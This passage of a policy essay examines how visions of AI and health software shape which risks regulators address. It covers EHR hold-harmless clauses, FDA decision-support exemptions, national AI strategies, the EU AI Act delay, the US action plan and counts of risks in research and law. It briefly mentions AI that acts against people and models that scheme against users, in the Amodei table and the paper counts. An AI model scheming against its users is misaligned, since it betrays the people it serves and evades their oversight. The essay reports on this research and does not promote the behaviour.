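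"Hold harmless" clauses in vendors' contracts made hospitals and clinicians responsible for injuries even when staff had followed the vendor's instructions. As Penn Medicine summarised the argument, vendors relied on the legal idea of the "learned intermediary", a trained professional who is supposed to notice a mistake before it reaches the patient. In one case, a trauma team noticed that the software had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. Other programs confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses, or removed warnings about fatal allergies, an error a doctor could notice only if they already knew about the allergy.

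Nondisclosure clauses stopped a hospital from discussing a fault publicly, or even with other customers who used the same product. Vendors also kept their knowledge of designs and faults confidential, according to a passage from the article quoted in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), a post on Health Care Renewal, a blog critical of the industry. Koppel and Kreda would not hold vendors responsible for misuse or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance.

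A contributor to The Health Care Blog defended the clauses, arguing that a vendor's first contract is only an opening bid, which a hospital can negotiate. That may be true of a large hospital with good lawyers. It seems less true of the industry as a whole, because ten of 11 contracts that journalists obtained through public records requests in 2015 protected potentially large amounts of information from disclosure. *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (Aller and Weiner, 2011) reported that the American Medical Informatics Association, the professional society for people who work on health software, had declared hold-harmless clauses unethical.

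The federal office that promoted electronic records asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to examine the software's safety. *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), the resulting report, lists dosing errors, delayed treatment and failure to detect fatal illnesses among the possible harms. The institute's committee found little evidence of how often these harms happened because there were no agreed measures of them, no central body collected reports, and contracts kept users from sharing screenshots of confusing displays. The committee called these barriers an unacceptable risk to safety.

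Commercial interest alone is enough to explain the clauses, since any firm would rather not pay for injuries or advertise its faults. But the clauses probably helped the vision survive. A legislator who asked in 2009 how many patients the software had harmed would have found no count, and could easily have mistaken that for a lack of harm.

The committee recommended requiring vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, and letting users report them voluntarily and in confidence. It wanted an independent body to investigate, modelled on the one that investigates air crashes. If the industry made too little progress, the health secretary should direct the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate electronic records. One member dissented and wanted strict regulation immediately. The fallback to FDA regulation resembles the kind of stopping condition that visions are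 supposed to lack, although the committee let the secretary decide how much progress was enough.

### What Congress exempted and required

Congress went another way in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Before the act, the FDA could have treated much clinical software as a medical device, though it had chosen not to regulate electronic records. Section 3060 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including records that do the work of a paper chart. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, it also exempted software that supports clinical decisions if the software meets four conditions:

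- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The last condition revives the FDA's 1987 idea that software is safe enough if a competent person can intervene. That idea is reasonable when a program shows its reasons to a doctor who has time to read them. But the software used by the doctors Koppel studied displayed allergy warnings only after they had ordered a drug, and some scrolled past the warnings and relied on the pharmacist. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, lists allergy and drug-interaction alerts among the functions that typically count as decision support. There is a good argument for exempting them, because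 a long review would delay tools that on average prevent injuries. However, the exemption depends on the software's purpose, and a hospital does not have to show that doctors read the alerts.

The act lets the FDA regulate exempt software again if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. To make that finding, the agency needs the kind of evidence that the Institute of Medicine's committee had been unable to obtain.

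Congress addressed some of the criticism about secrecy. The act prohibits vendors that want federal certification from restricting what customers say about a product's usability, its security or their experience of using it. Certification matters to vendors because hospitals needed certified software to receive the HITECH payments. The health department issued the detailed rules in 2020. Vendors had imposed such restrictions until then. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (2018) describes a hospital's chief informatics officer whose vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The officer could not share the document that set out the limits.

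The act did not create the compulsory reporting or the independent investigator that the committee had wanted. Apathy, Howe and colleagues noted in *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (2022) that some certified products failed to meet certification requirements and might endanger patients. A year later, *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* still presented shared responsibility between vendors and hospitals as a model regulators could adopt.

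The FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. The earlier guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, complained that it added conditions the law did not contain. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now uses "enforcement discretion", choosing not to apply the device rules, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example from the new guidance, a program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to revise.

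FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. The next day, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Makary tied the change to a promise about AI, but vendors had wanted looser rules for years, and the legal complaint about the 2022 text could have been enough by itself to prompt it.

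That January guidance is still in force in December 2026, while the FDA works on rules for newer systems. In August the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and asked for views on how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). In October it listed AI guidance among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

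The paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach and also asks the agency to consider how hospitals fit such tools into their work. That request matters because many of the dangers of the software Koppel studied came from its poor connections to the pharmacy's computer, the paper chart and ward routines, which neither measure covers directly. The software would also have scored very low on independence, since doctors entered every order and a pharmacist checked each one.

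## Document analysis: what current visions promise and what rules followed

Makary used familiar language when he loosened the rules on clinical software and called the change support for AI. Governments had been publishing strategies, action plans and speeches about a future with AI since about 2017, and companies and think tanks had added essays and forecasts. Researchers can compare the benefits promised in these documents with the dangers mentioned. To show that a document changed a rule, they need further evidence, such as a regulator citing the document as a reason.

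### How researchers code a national strategy

Coding a document means marking the passages that bear on particular questions or themes, then comparing them across documents. For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) coded 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including defence plans, the report of a White House meeting with industry and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They first read everything without regard to country and noted recurring themes. They then worked out how the themes fitted together into a story, and finally looked at how the countries differed.

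The story was much the same in all four. AI is a historic break that will come whatever anyone does, and a country that adopts it slowly will lose wealth and security. Nobody can be sure how it will turn out, so the nation needs leaders who act now. German officials warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these claims do not fit together well, because leaders have little to decide if AI is unstoppable. The story leaves room for some decisions, such as how to catch up or where to spend, but very little for asking whether a particular ministry needs AI at all. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complained that the aim is always to fix AI systems and never to use a different system, or none.

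The countries differed in what they wanted AI for. German officials concentrated on manufacturing, and the Trump administration on free markets and American workers. Chinese planners wrote in 2017 that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. Eight months later Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. This contrast is the study's best evidence that a vision affects which risks its supporters notice, but it has the same weakness as the comparison of nuclear power in America and South Korea. China and France have different political systems, which could explain both the visions and the attitudes to surveillance.

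The documents also differ in kind, so a president's speech at the Collège de France can discuss Descartes in a way that a defence strategy cannot. Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that governments become locked in once they have spent money and made promises, because turning back would be expensive and embarrassing. That is plausible, but they did not follow any budget or programme to check.

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines a larger and more uniform set, 22 strategies from 21 European countries totaling 1,068 pages. It finds the same urgency, which the strategies' writers usually created by pairing a hope with a fear. The Belgian strategy, for example, first offers people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind". Such passages present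 a shortage of AI as the danger.

Other passages do deal with how institutions behave. The Dutch strategy, for example, calls for people to know when an AI has made a decision and who is responsible for it. At least some national strategies therefore addressed responsibility for mistakes.

Bucher and colleagues also had unusual access to the writing of these texts. One of them took part in three national committees over six months, and the team interviewed policy advisers who had worked on strategies. One adviser said that the goals were deliberately generic and that part of the purpose was "creating something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. This is direct testimony that some writers meant their visions to authorise later measures. Three interviews cannot show how common that intention was, and Bucher and colleagues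 say they did not trace effects on anyone's behaviour.

Their account also suggests a mundane reason why European strategies resemble one another. In December 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called on every member state to have a strategy by mid-2019. Governments that answer the same request at about the same time tend to produce similar documents.

In *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*, Kerr, Barry and Kelleher examined 41 documents from the EU, Britain and Ireland and found that official statements drew on the same consultants: McKinsey, Accenture and Gartner. An Irish policy agency took its definition of "deep analytical talent" from a McKinsey study, and the European Commission cited McKinsey and Accenture in its 2018 paper on AI.

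Kerr and colleagues use a distinction from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that helps in interpreting such citations. Performativity is *generic* when people take up a theory or phrase without doing anything differently, and *effective* when it changes what they do. A footnote to McKinsey is evidence of generic performativity, but the claim that visions steer attention to risk needs evidence of effective performativity.

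### Three manifestos and 302 submissions

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three visions of AI, including one that is itself a warning. Their texts were a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could destroy humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities. They asked four questions about each text: what future its writers want or fear, whom that future would help or hurt, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

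Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, and treats regulators and sceptics as obstacles. MIRI's staff want governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development. DAIR's staff want communities to help design research, to be paid for it, and to be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy each proposes.

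This description fits MIRI and Andreessen better than DAIR, whose staff say outright that people can reshape or reject AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev fit DAIR into the pattern by relying on its claim that AI will deepen inequality if nobody resists. By that standard almost every warning is deterministic, including a doctor's warning about smoking.

The choice of one text for each camp is a more serious problem. DAIR's text is about how to do research, MIRI's argues about a danger, and Andreessen's urges people to act, so they probably differ partly because they are different kinds of document. One text cannot show whether a view belongs to the whole camp or only to its writer. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and it works as one, but it cannot support a claim about what accelerationists or critical scholars in general leave out. The three camps also have no place for people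 like Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects enormous benefits from AI, fears a catastrophe and sells the technology.

The political scientist Onur Bakiner avoided this problem in a 2023 study by reading 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, Bakiner found that companies, campaigners and other groups framed their concerns differently and disagreed about what AI is, how far law can guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with lawmakers about how the features of AI should shape regulation. With so many texts, a reader can see disagreement within groups as well as between them.

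Submissions to a consultation are closer to lawmaking than manifestos are, because people write them to change a particular text. But they come only from those with the time and staff to write them, and they don't show whose requests succeeded. To find that out, an investigator would have to follow a clause through successive drafts and match the changes to the requests.

### Newer visions and the risks in them

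The studies of national strategies mostly cover documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table compares four later texts on the same questions. Two are essays by Amodei, the second of which, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January 2026. The other two, both from 2025, are the British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the investor Matt Clifford, and the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*.

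| Text | Institutions promised | Evidence and dates | Conditions | Main risks named | Who answers for an institution's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Laboratories that do 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10; fairer courts and better public services | Reasoning from past discoveries; powerful AI possibly by 2026 | Experiments, data and human institutions limit the pace | Authoritarian use, unequal access, loss of meaning in work | Not stated |
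| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | The same benefits, if society gets through a dangerous period | Trends in capability and tests of models; powerful AI possibly within one or two years | Safety research, transparency laws, limits on chip exports | AI that acts against people, biological weapons, seizure of power, mass job losses | Not stated |
| UK *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) | Public services that try out AI tools and spread the ones that work | Economic estimates; 20 times more public computing power by 2030 | Computing power, data, skills, regulators that support growth | Serious safety risks, lost public trust, reliance on other countries' technology | Not stated |
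| *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) | Agencies, armed forces and industries that adopt AI quickly | Competition with other countries; few dates | Lighter regulation, more electricity and data centres | Biological and cyber attacks, foreign rivals, faked evidence in court, unpredictable models | Not stated |

Amodei's essay of January 2026 presents a company's vision, but it is mostly about danger. Amodei even discusses people who become addicted to AI or let it run their lives, harms that a well-functioning product could cause. Most of the risks he selects come from a model that turns against its users, or from a person or government that uses a capable model to do harm. He gives much less attention to risks such as an overworked welfare office that stops checking its software.

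There are good reasons for the choice. A pandemic would be far worse than a batch of wrong benefit payments, and the maker of a model can do more about weapons than about the staffing of a welfare office. The choice also suits the company, because a dangerous product makes its maker look like the necessary steward Barkett describes. We cannot tell from the essay which reason counted for more. In 2024 Amodei suggested that AI could help make legal decisions more impartial, and added that it need not replace judges. He thought researchers could inspect such a system for hidden bias, which is a fault in the model. Better inspection tools would not solve the separate problem of what a court should do when its judges stop disagreeing with the system.

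In the American plan, officials acknowledge that nobody fully understands how the most advanced models work inside. One reason they give for concern is that this makes the models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and they recommend research to fix it. The risk gets attention partly because it hinders adoption, as one would expect from Brown and Michael's account of barriers. The officials similarly list distrust and complicated regulation among the reasons health care has adopted AI slowly. Distrust may be an obstacle, but in a hospital that has seen dosing errors it may also be evidence of risk.

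The UK plan recommends that departments look for promising tools, try them out and only then spread them widely. A trial can end in rejection, so this is better than a vision that can't be shown to fail. How well it works would depend on what the departments measure, as doctors at the Pittsburgh hospital showed when they counted deaths as well as drug errors.

Savings are a large part of the case for AI in government. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), from the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former British prime minister, gives a much-quoted estimate of about £40 billion a year in possible savings. For a companion paper on the public workforce, the institute's researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge which of some 20,000 work tasks from an American database of occupations AI could help with. They concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector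 tasks.

The reasoning resembles RAND's formula for health records and has the same gap between saving time and saving money. The researchers used a language model to estimate the share of work saved from task descriptions, and nobody had timed the work in an office. AI systems can do much more in 2026 than GPT-4 could in 2024, so the researchers may well have underestimated what software can do. Their savings estimate could still be too high if officials spend the time they gain checking the results.

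*The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper by former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves and several co-authors, describes public offices in which AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, handle much of the casework while officials supervise. Since the 1980s, the FDA and software vendors have relied on a different safeguard, a professional who reviews each recommendation. An official who supervises a thousand cases at once may notice a shift in the average but is unlikely to notice one wrong refusal.

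The same problem arises in laboratories. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An *oracle* searches and summarises the literature. A *surrogate* generates data that are hard to collect, for instance by standing in for human volunteers. A *quant* analyses data sets too large for people, and an *arbiter* judges papers and grant applications.

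Messeri and Crockett worry about scientists who trust AI tools. A researcher may mistake a tool's ability to predict something for their own understanding of it. Scientists in a field may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. For example, if psychologists replace volunteers with a model, they will favour questions that a model can answer in words over those that require a person to be physically present. Scientists may also think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects the views of the people who built it and wrote its training data.

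None of this requires the AI to make a mistake, and the danger could grow as the tools improve, because people trust better tools more. Messeri and Crockett drew on research on how people think and on the philosophy of science. They did not measure understanding in laboratories that had adopted AI, so their paper is a well-reasoned prediction. The two academics, who had no product to sell, described the type of failure that promoters would be expected to miss.

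### When the frightening vision reaches politicians

Catastrophic visions have also reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or ends human control, and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. By their account, much of this literature covers what a machine might become, with little on the organisations that would have to build it, run it and connect it to anything important.

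The link between these visions and official texts is well documented in two cases. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety, an American campaign and research group, had published that year. The same group helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test advanced models for catastrophic risks. However, the speech shows only that the group's wording spread, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

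Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they say that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, because Andreessen's manifesto treats such fears as an enemy of progress. The reviewers are also critics of the literature they review. They searched for papers in September 2024, so the review does not include later findings from tests of newer models.

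### From guidelines to the AI Act

Europe has a documented path from a vision to a law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The EU adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in 2024, and its preamble refers to the guidelines by name. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the guidelines, the Act and the code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. It codes each text for eight things, including the future its writers want, the actors they hold responsible and the risks they name.

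The concerns narrowed as the rules developed. The expert group asked developers to consider effects on society and the environment, and warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning about a particular situation. The code of practice bases trust on documents. A company writes a safety framework, tests its model, reports the results, and releases the model if the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria the company has defined. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the Act and the code leave out the environmental damage from AI and the labour of the people, often in poorer countries, who label its training data.

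They overstate the point about the environment, because the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy use. The point about data workers seems fair. They attribute the narrowing to lobbying and to a belief that social problems have technical solutions. Some of it may have happened simply because an inspector can check whether a company has filed a report but would struggle to check whether its staff have reasoned well.

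The Act also sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that a system in a low-risk category can do harm because of how people use it. Koppel's ordering software would be hard to categorize for the same reason.

### Europe's high-risk timetable

The Act's high-risk category covers AI in many institutions, including systems that schools use to assess students, employers use to choose staff, and welfare offices use to decide on benefits. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and the organisations that use them also have duties. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026.

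The case for postponing the AI Act's rules grew out of a vision of Europe as a competitor. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and gave the burden of digital regulation as one reason. Oleart and Flores Moleón note that the Commission wrote of an "AI race" in its 2025 *AI Continent Action Plan*. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and in September Draghi called for a pause in the stage covering high-risk systems.

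On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until at the latest December 2027 for most systems and until at the latest August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make these dates fixed.

The Commission justified the delay as a way to simplify rules and help European companies compete, but the competitiveness argument may not have caused it. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules, so an official with no interest in any race could also have wanted more time. Draghi's argument may have mattered most in ruling out the option of keeping the date and publishing simpler guidance, but nothing on record settles that.

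The delay also affected some risks more than others. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the postponement did not change them. For the most powerful models, these duties cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the agreed dates, the duties for AI in a school or welfare office start more than two years later. One would expect this order if catastrophic visions attract more attention than institutional failures. But the original Act had already scheduled the rules in this order, and the code of practice was ready in 2025 while the standards for high-risk systems were not.

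### The American plan and the agencies

In the United States, the policy came before the vision. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, in which he told his advisers to write an action plan. They published it in July, with more than 90 recommended actions.

The action plan asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to review the previous administration's orders against companies and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, citing the plan as a reason, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews for products the user had never tried.

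This link from vision to rule is about as clear as such links get, but the plan may not have changed anyone's mind. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC by then, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, ten months before the plan existed. The plan probably gave him a mandate for something he already wanted to do, which is how the European adviser said a strategy should work.

The link is weaker for state laws. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatened some states' broadband funds and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order closely resembles the recommendation, but Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI before the plan appeared, and the Senate had rejected the attempt by 99 votes to 1. The same political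 aim could have produced the plan and the order independently.

The claim that the plan led the FDA to change its guidance in January 2026 is mostly inference, because vendors already wanted looser rules. Establishing it would require internal documents or testimony showing that the agency would otherwise have left the guidance alone.

The American officials also chose among risks more openly than the Europeans did. The plan supports government tests of advanced models for dangers to national security and stricter screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. This is direct evidence that a policy vision can try to narrow attention. The reason was political disagreement about whether those subjects belong in the guide,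 which better evidence about harm probably would not have settled.

### Do newspapers repeat the promises?

Newspapers could correct a one-sided vision or spread it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzes 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including benefits, costs, sources and exaggerated language, and tests showed that they generally agreed.

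Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Extravagant promises were rare, usually took up a sentence or two, and usually came from someone in the industry. More often, journalists wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable, with benefits dominant in 58% of its articles compared with 29% in *The Washington Post*, but it also ran pieces that criticised the hype.

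The sources made a large difference. Vicsek and colleagues noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, and they counted university researchers who were developing it as having one.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
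| Only people without a stake, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some of the link between quoting vendors and favorable coverage probably arises because the topic affects whom reporters call. A reporter writing about a new product calls its maker, while one writing about police surveillance calls somebody else. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only interested parties were still mainly about costs, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The figure was 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

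The type of criticism matters more for identifying neglected risks. More than half of the articles mentioned shortcomings in what AI could do. About a quarter mentioned power and regulation, a quarter bias or inequality, and a fifth surveillance or privacy. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses. None of Vicsek and colleagues' cost categories covers harms that can come from relying on a system that works, such as lost skills or unchecked decisions, although the 14% of articles with some "other cost" may include a few examples.

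Journalists that year were therefore sceptical mainly about whether AI would do what its makers promised. Many of those promises have since come true, which has made much of this criticism outdated. The articles date from a lull just before ChatGPT, when these newspapers published far less about AI than in 2023, so they don't show what coverage is like now. Vicsek and colleagues mention some later studies that found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT and one in which positive coverage still dominated. Most of that research covers only headlines or parts of articles, because there are now too many articles to code in full.

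## Counts: which risks research papers and laws cover

Language models can sort more papers and laws than a team of people could read, and several research groups have used them to count which AI risks researchers, legislators and companies write about. Because the counts cover thousands of documents, a single manifesto doesn't have to represent a whole camp. The counts show which risks get attention, but not why.

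### Research papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then used an OpenAI model to check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models and on *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as people intend.

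In a separate keyword search of all 9,439 papers, the researchers looked for topics that matter once the public is using a system: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, copyright, disclosure, and behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) matched, with credit for joint papers divided among institutions.

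These are shares of all papers on generative AI, of which safety and reliability papers of every kind made up only about 16% at the companies and 12% at the universities. The keyword searches could also miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. For medicine, the researchers searched for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they would miss a paper about chatbots that give patients bad advice unless its abstract used one of those words. No keyword covers schools, courts or welfare offices. But only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the financial ones were safety papers, and many of the others may simply describe a new tool. The true share of papers on high-stakes uses could therefore be higher or lower than 4% or 6%.

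The differences between topics are more informative. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy problems, including invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On medicine, the companies published 9 and the universities 53. A model that invents facts is hard to sell, so inaccuracy is a barrier Brown and Michael would expect promoters to work on. Ordinary commercial interest would also explain the pattern, and a few dozen papers are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

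They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread from company laboratories into universities. If they are right, a frightening vision helped turn research away from deployed products. They did not test either explanation. The small gap between 4% and 6% is some evidence against the commercial explanation, because universities do not sell chatbots, though academics may follow industry's choice of topics, as Chalkidis and Søgaard believe.

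A newer, larger count gives some reason to doubt the philosophical explanation. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences on AI and its ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the dangers most prominent in catastrophic visions, such as models that scheme against their users or help make biological weapons. Nearly three quarters were about how models work inside, attacks that make them misbehave, or training them to behave well.

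A paper's topic is a poor guide to its author's motive, because a researcher who fears catastrophe may well choose to study how models work inside. Some of this work also doesn't appear at conferences. Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's papers from the company's website because their main database contained none.

Silva and Oduro's figures support the complaint about deployment more clearly. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 25 were mainly about AI in the public sector.

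Silva and Oduro's main concern is that safety researchers neglect harm to Black people, and only eight of the safety papers mention race at all. Part of that result comes from their definitions, which counted only work on highly capable systems as safety research and classed most papers on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and add a check that does not depend on the labels, finding that three of all 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem. A word count in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests a similar division. Catastrophic risk appeared only in safety papers, while labour and the environment were much more prominent in ethics papers.

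### A thousand governance documents

The broadest count of laws and policies comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, standards and other official documents about AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used AGORA to pilot a method of sorting documents by the risks they address. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

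The team used a list of 24 risks that several of its members had helped to compile from existing classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the largest numbers of documents cover these five:

- security weaknesses in AI systems
- governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI
- lack of capability or robustness, meaning systems that work unreliably
- loss of privacy
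- lack of transparency

Research papers and laws least often cover AI welfare and rights, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work and creativity, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

The team suggests that legislators write more about risks that fit established legal concepts or have technical frameworks ready. Privacy and computer security had laws and specialists long before generative AI, while AI systems that bargain with one another have no comparable body of rules. This explanation doesn't depend on visions of AI-transformed institutions, and it fits the risks at the top of the list well.

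Six documents is a small test for a model that then classified a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way. It also warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance, and that most of the archive comes from the United States.

### Federal documents and expert ratings

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from this archive, dated January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They recorded which of the 24 risks and which of 14 economic sectors each document mentioned, and whether it described measures in detail or gave the subject at most a few sentences.

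| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
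| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Three times as many documents mention unreliable systems as mention people relying on systems too much. The theory of promises predicts this, because unreliability reduces the promised benefit, whereas people can come to rely too much on a system because it works well. But officials can also test a program's accuracy more easily than its users' dependence on it, and the counts don't measure how hard each risk is to study.

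The theory explains governance failure less well, since that risk ranks near the top but is hardly a barrier to selling software. *Competitive dynamics*, the risk that rivals racing to build AI will release unsafe systems, may rank so high partly because the model tends to credit documents with covering risks they don't cover. For example, it could misclassify a bill that urges America to win the race as one that addresses the dangers of racing.

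To judge whether attention matched need, Hung and colleagues used ratings from a companion project, Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In three anonymous rounds, 272 experts on AI rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

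divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

Suppose the experts rate hospitals 4 for some risk, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention health care. The rating becomes (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A positive score means the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest.

Hung and colleagues point out that most scores are positive because of how they are calculated. A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so a sector with that rating has to appear in half of all the documents on a risk to score zero, and a sector rated 5 has to appear in all of them. Most bills are narrow, and a legislature has no reason to mention banks in every document on AI security. The scores can rank sectors, but a score of 0.55 does not mean that just over half of the necessary rules are missing.

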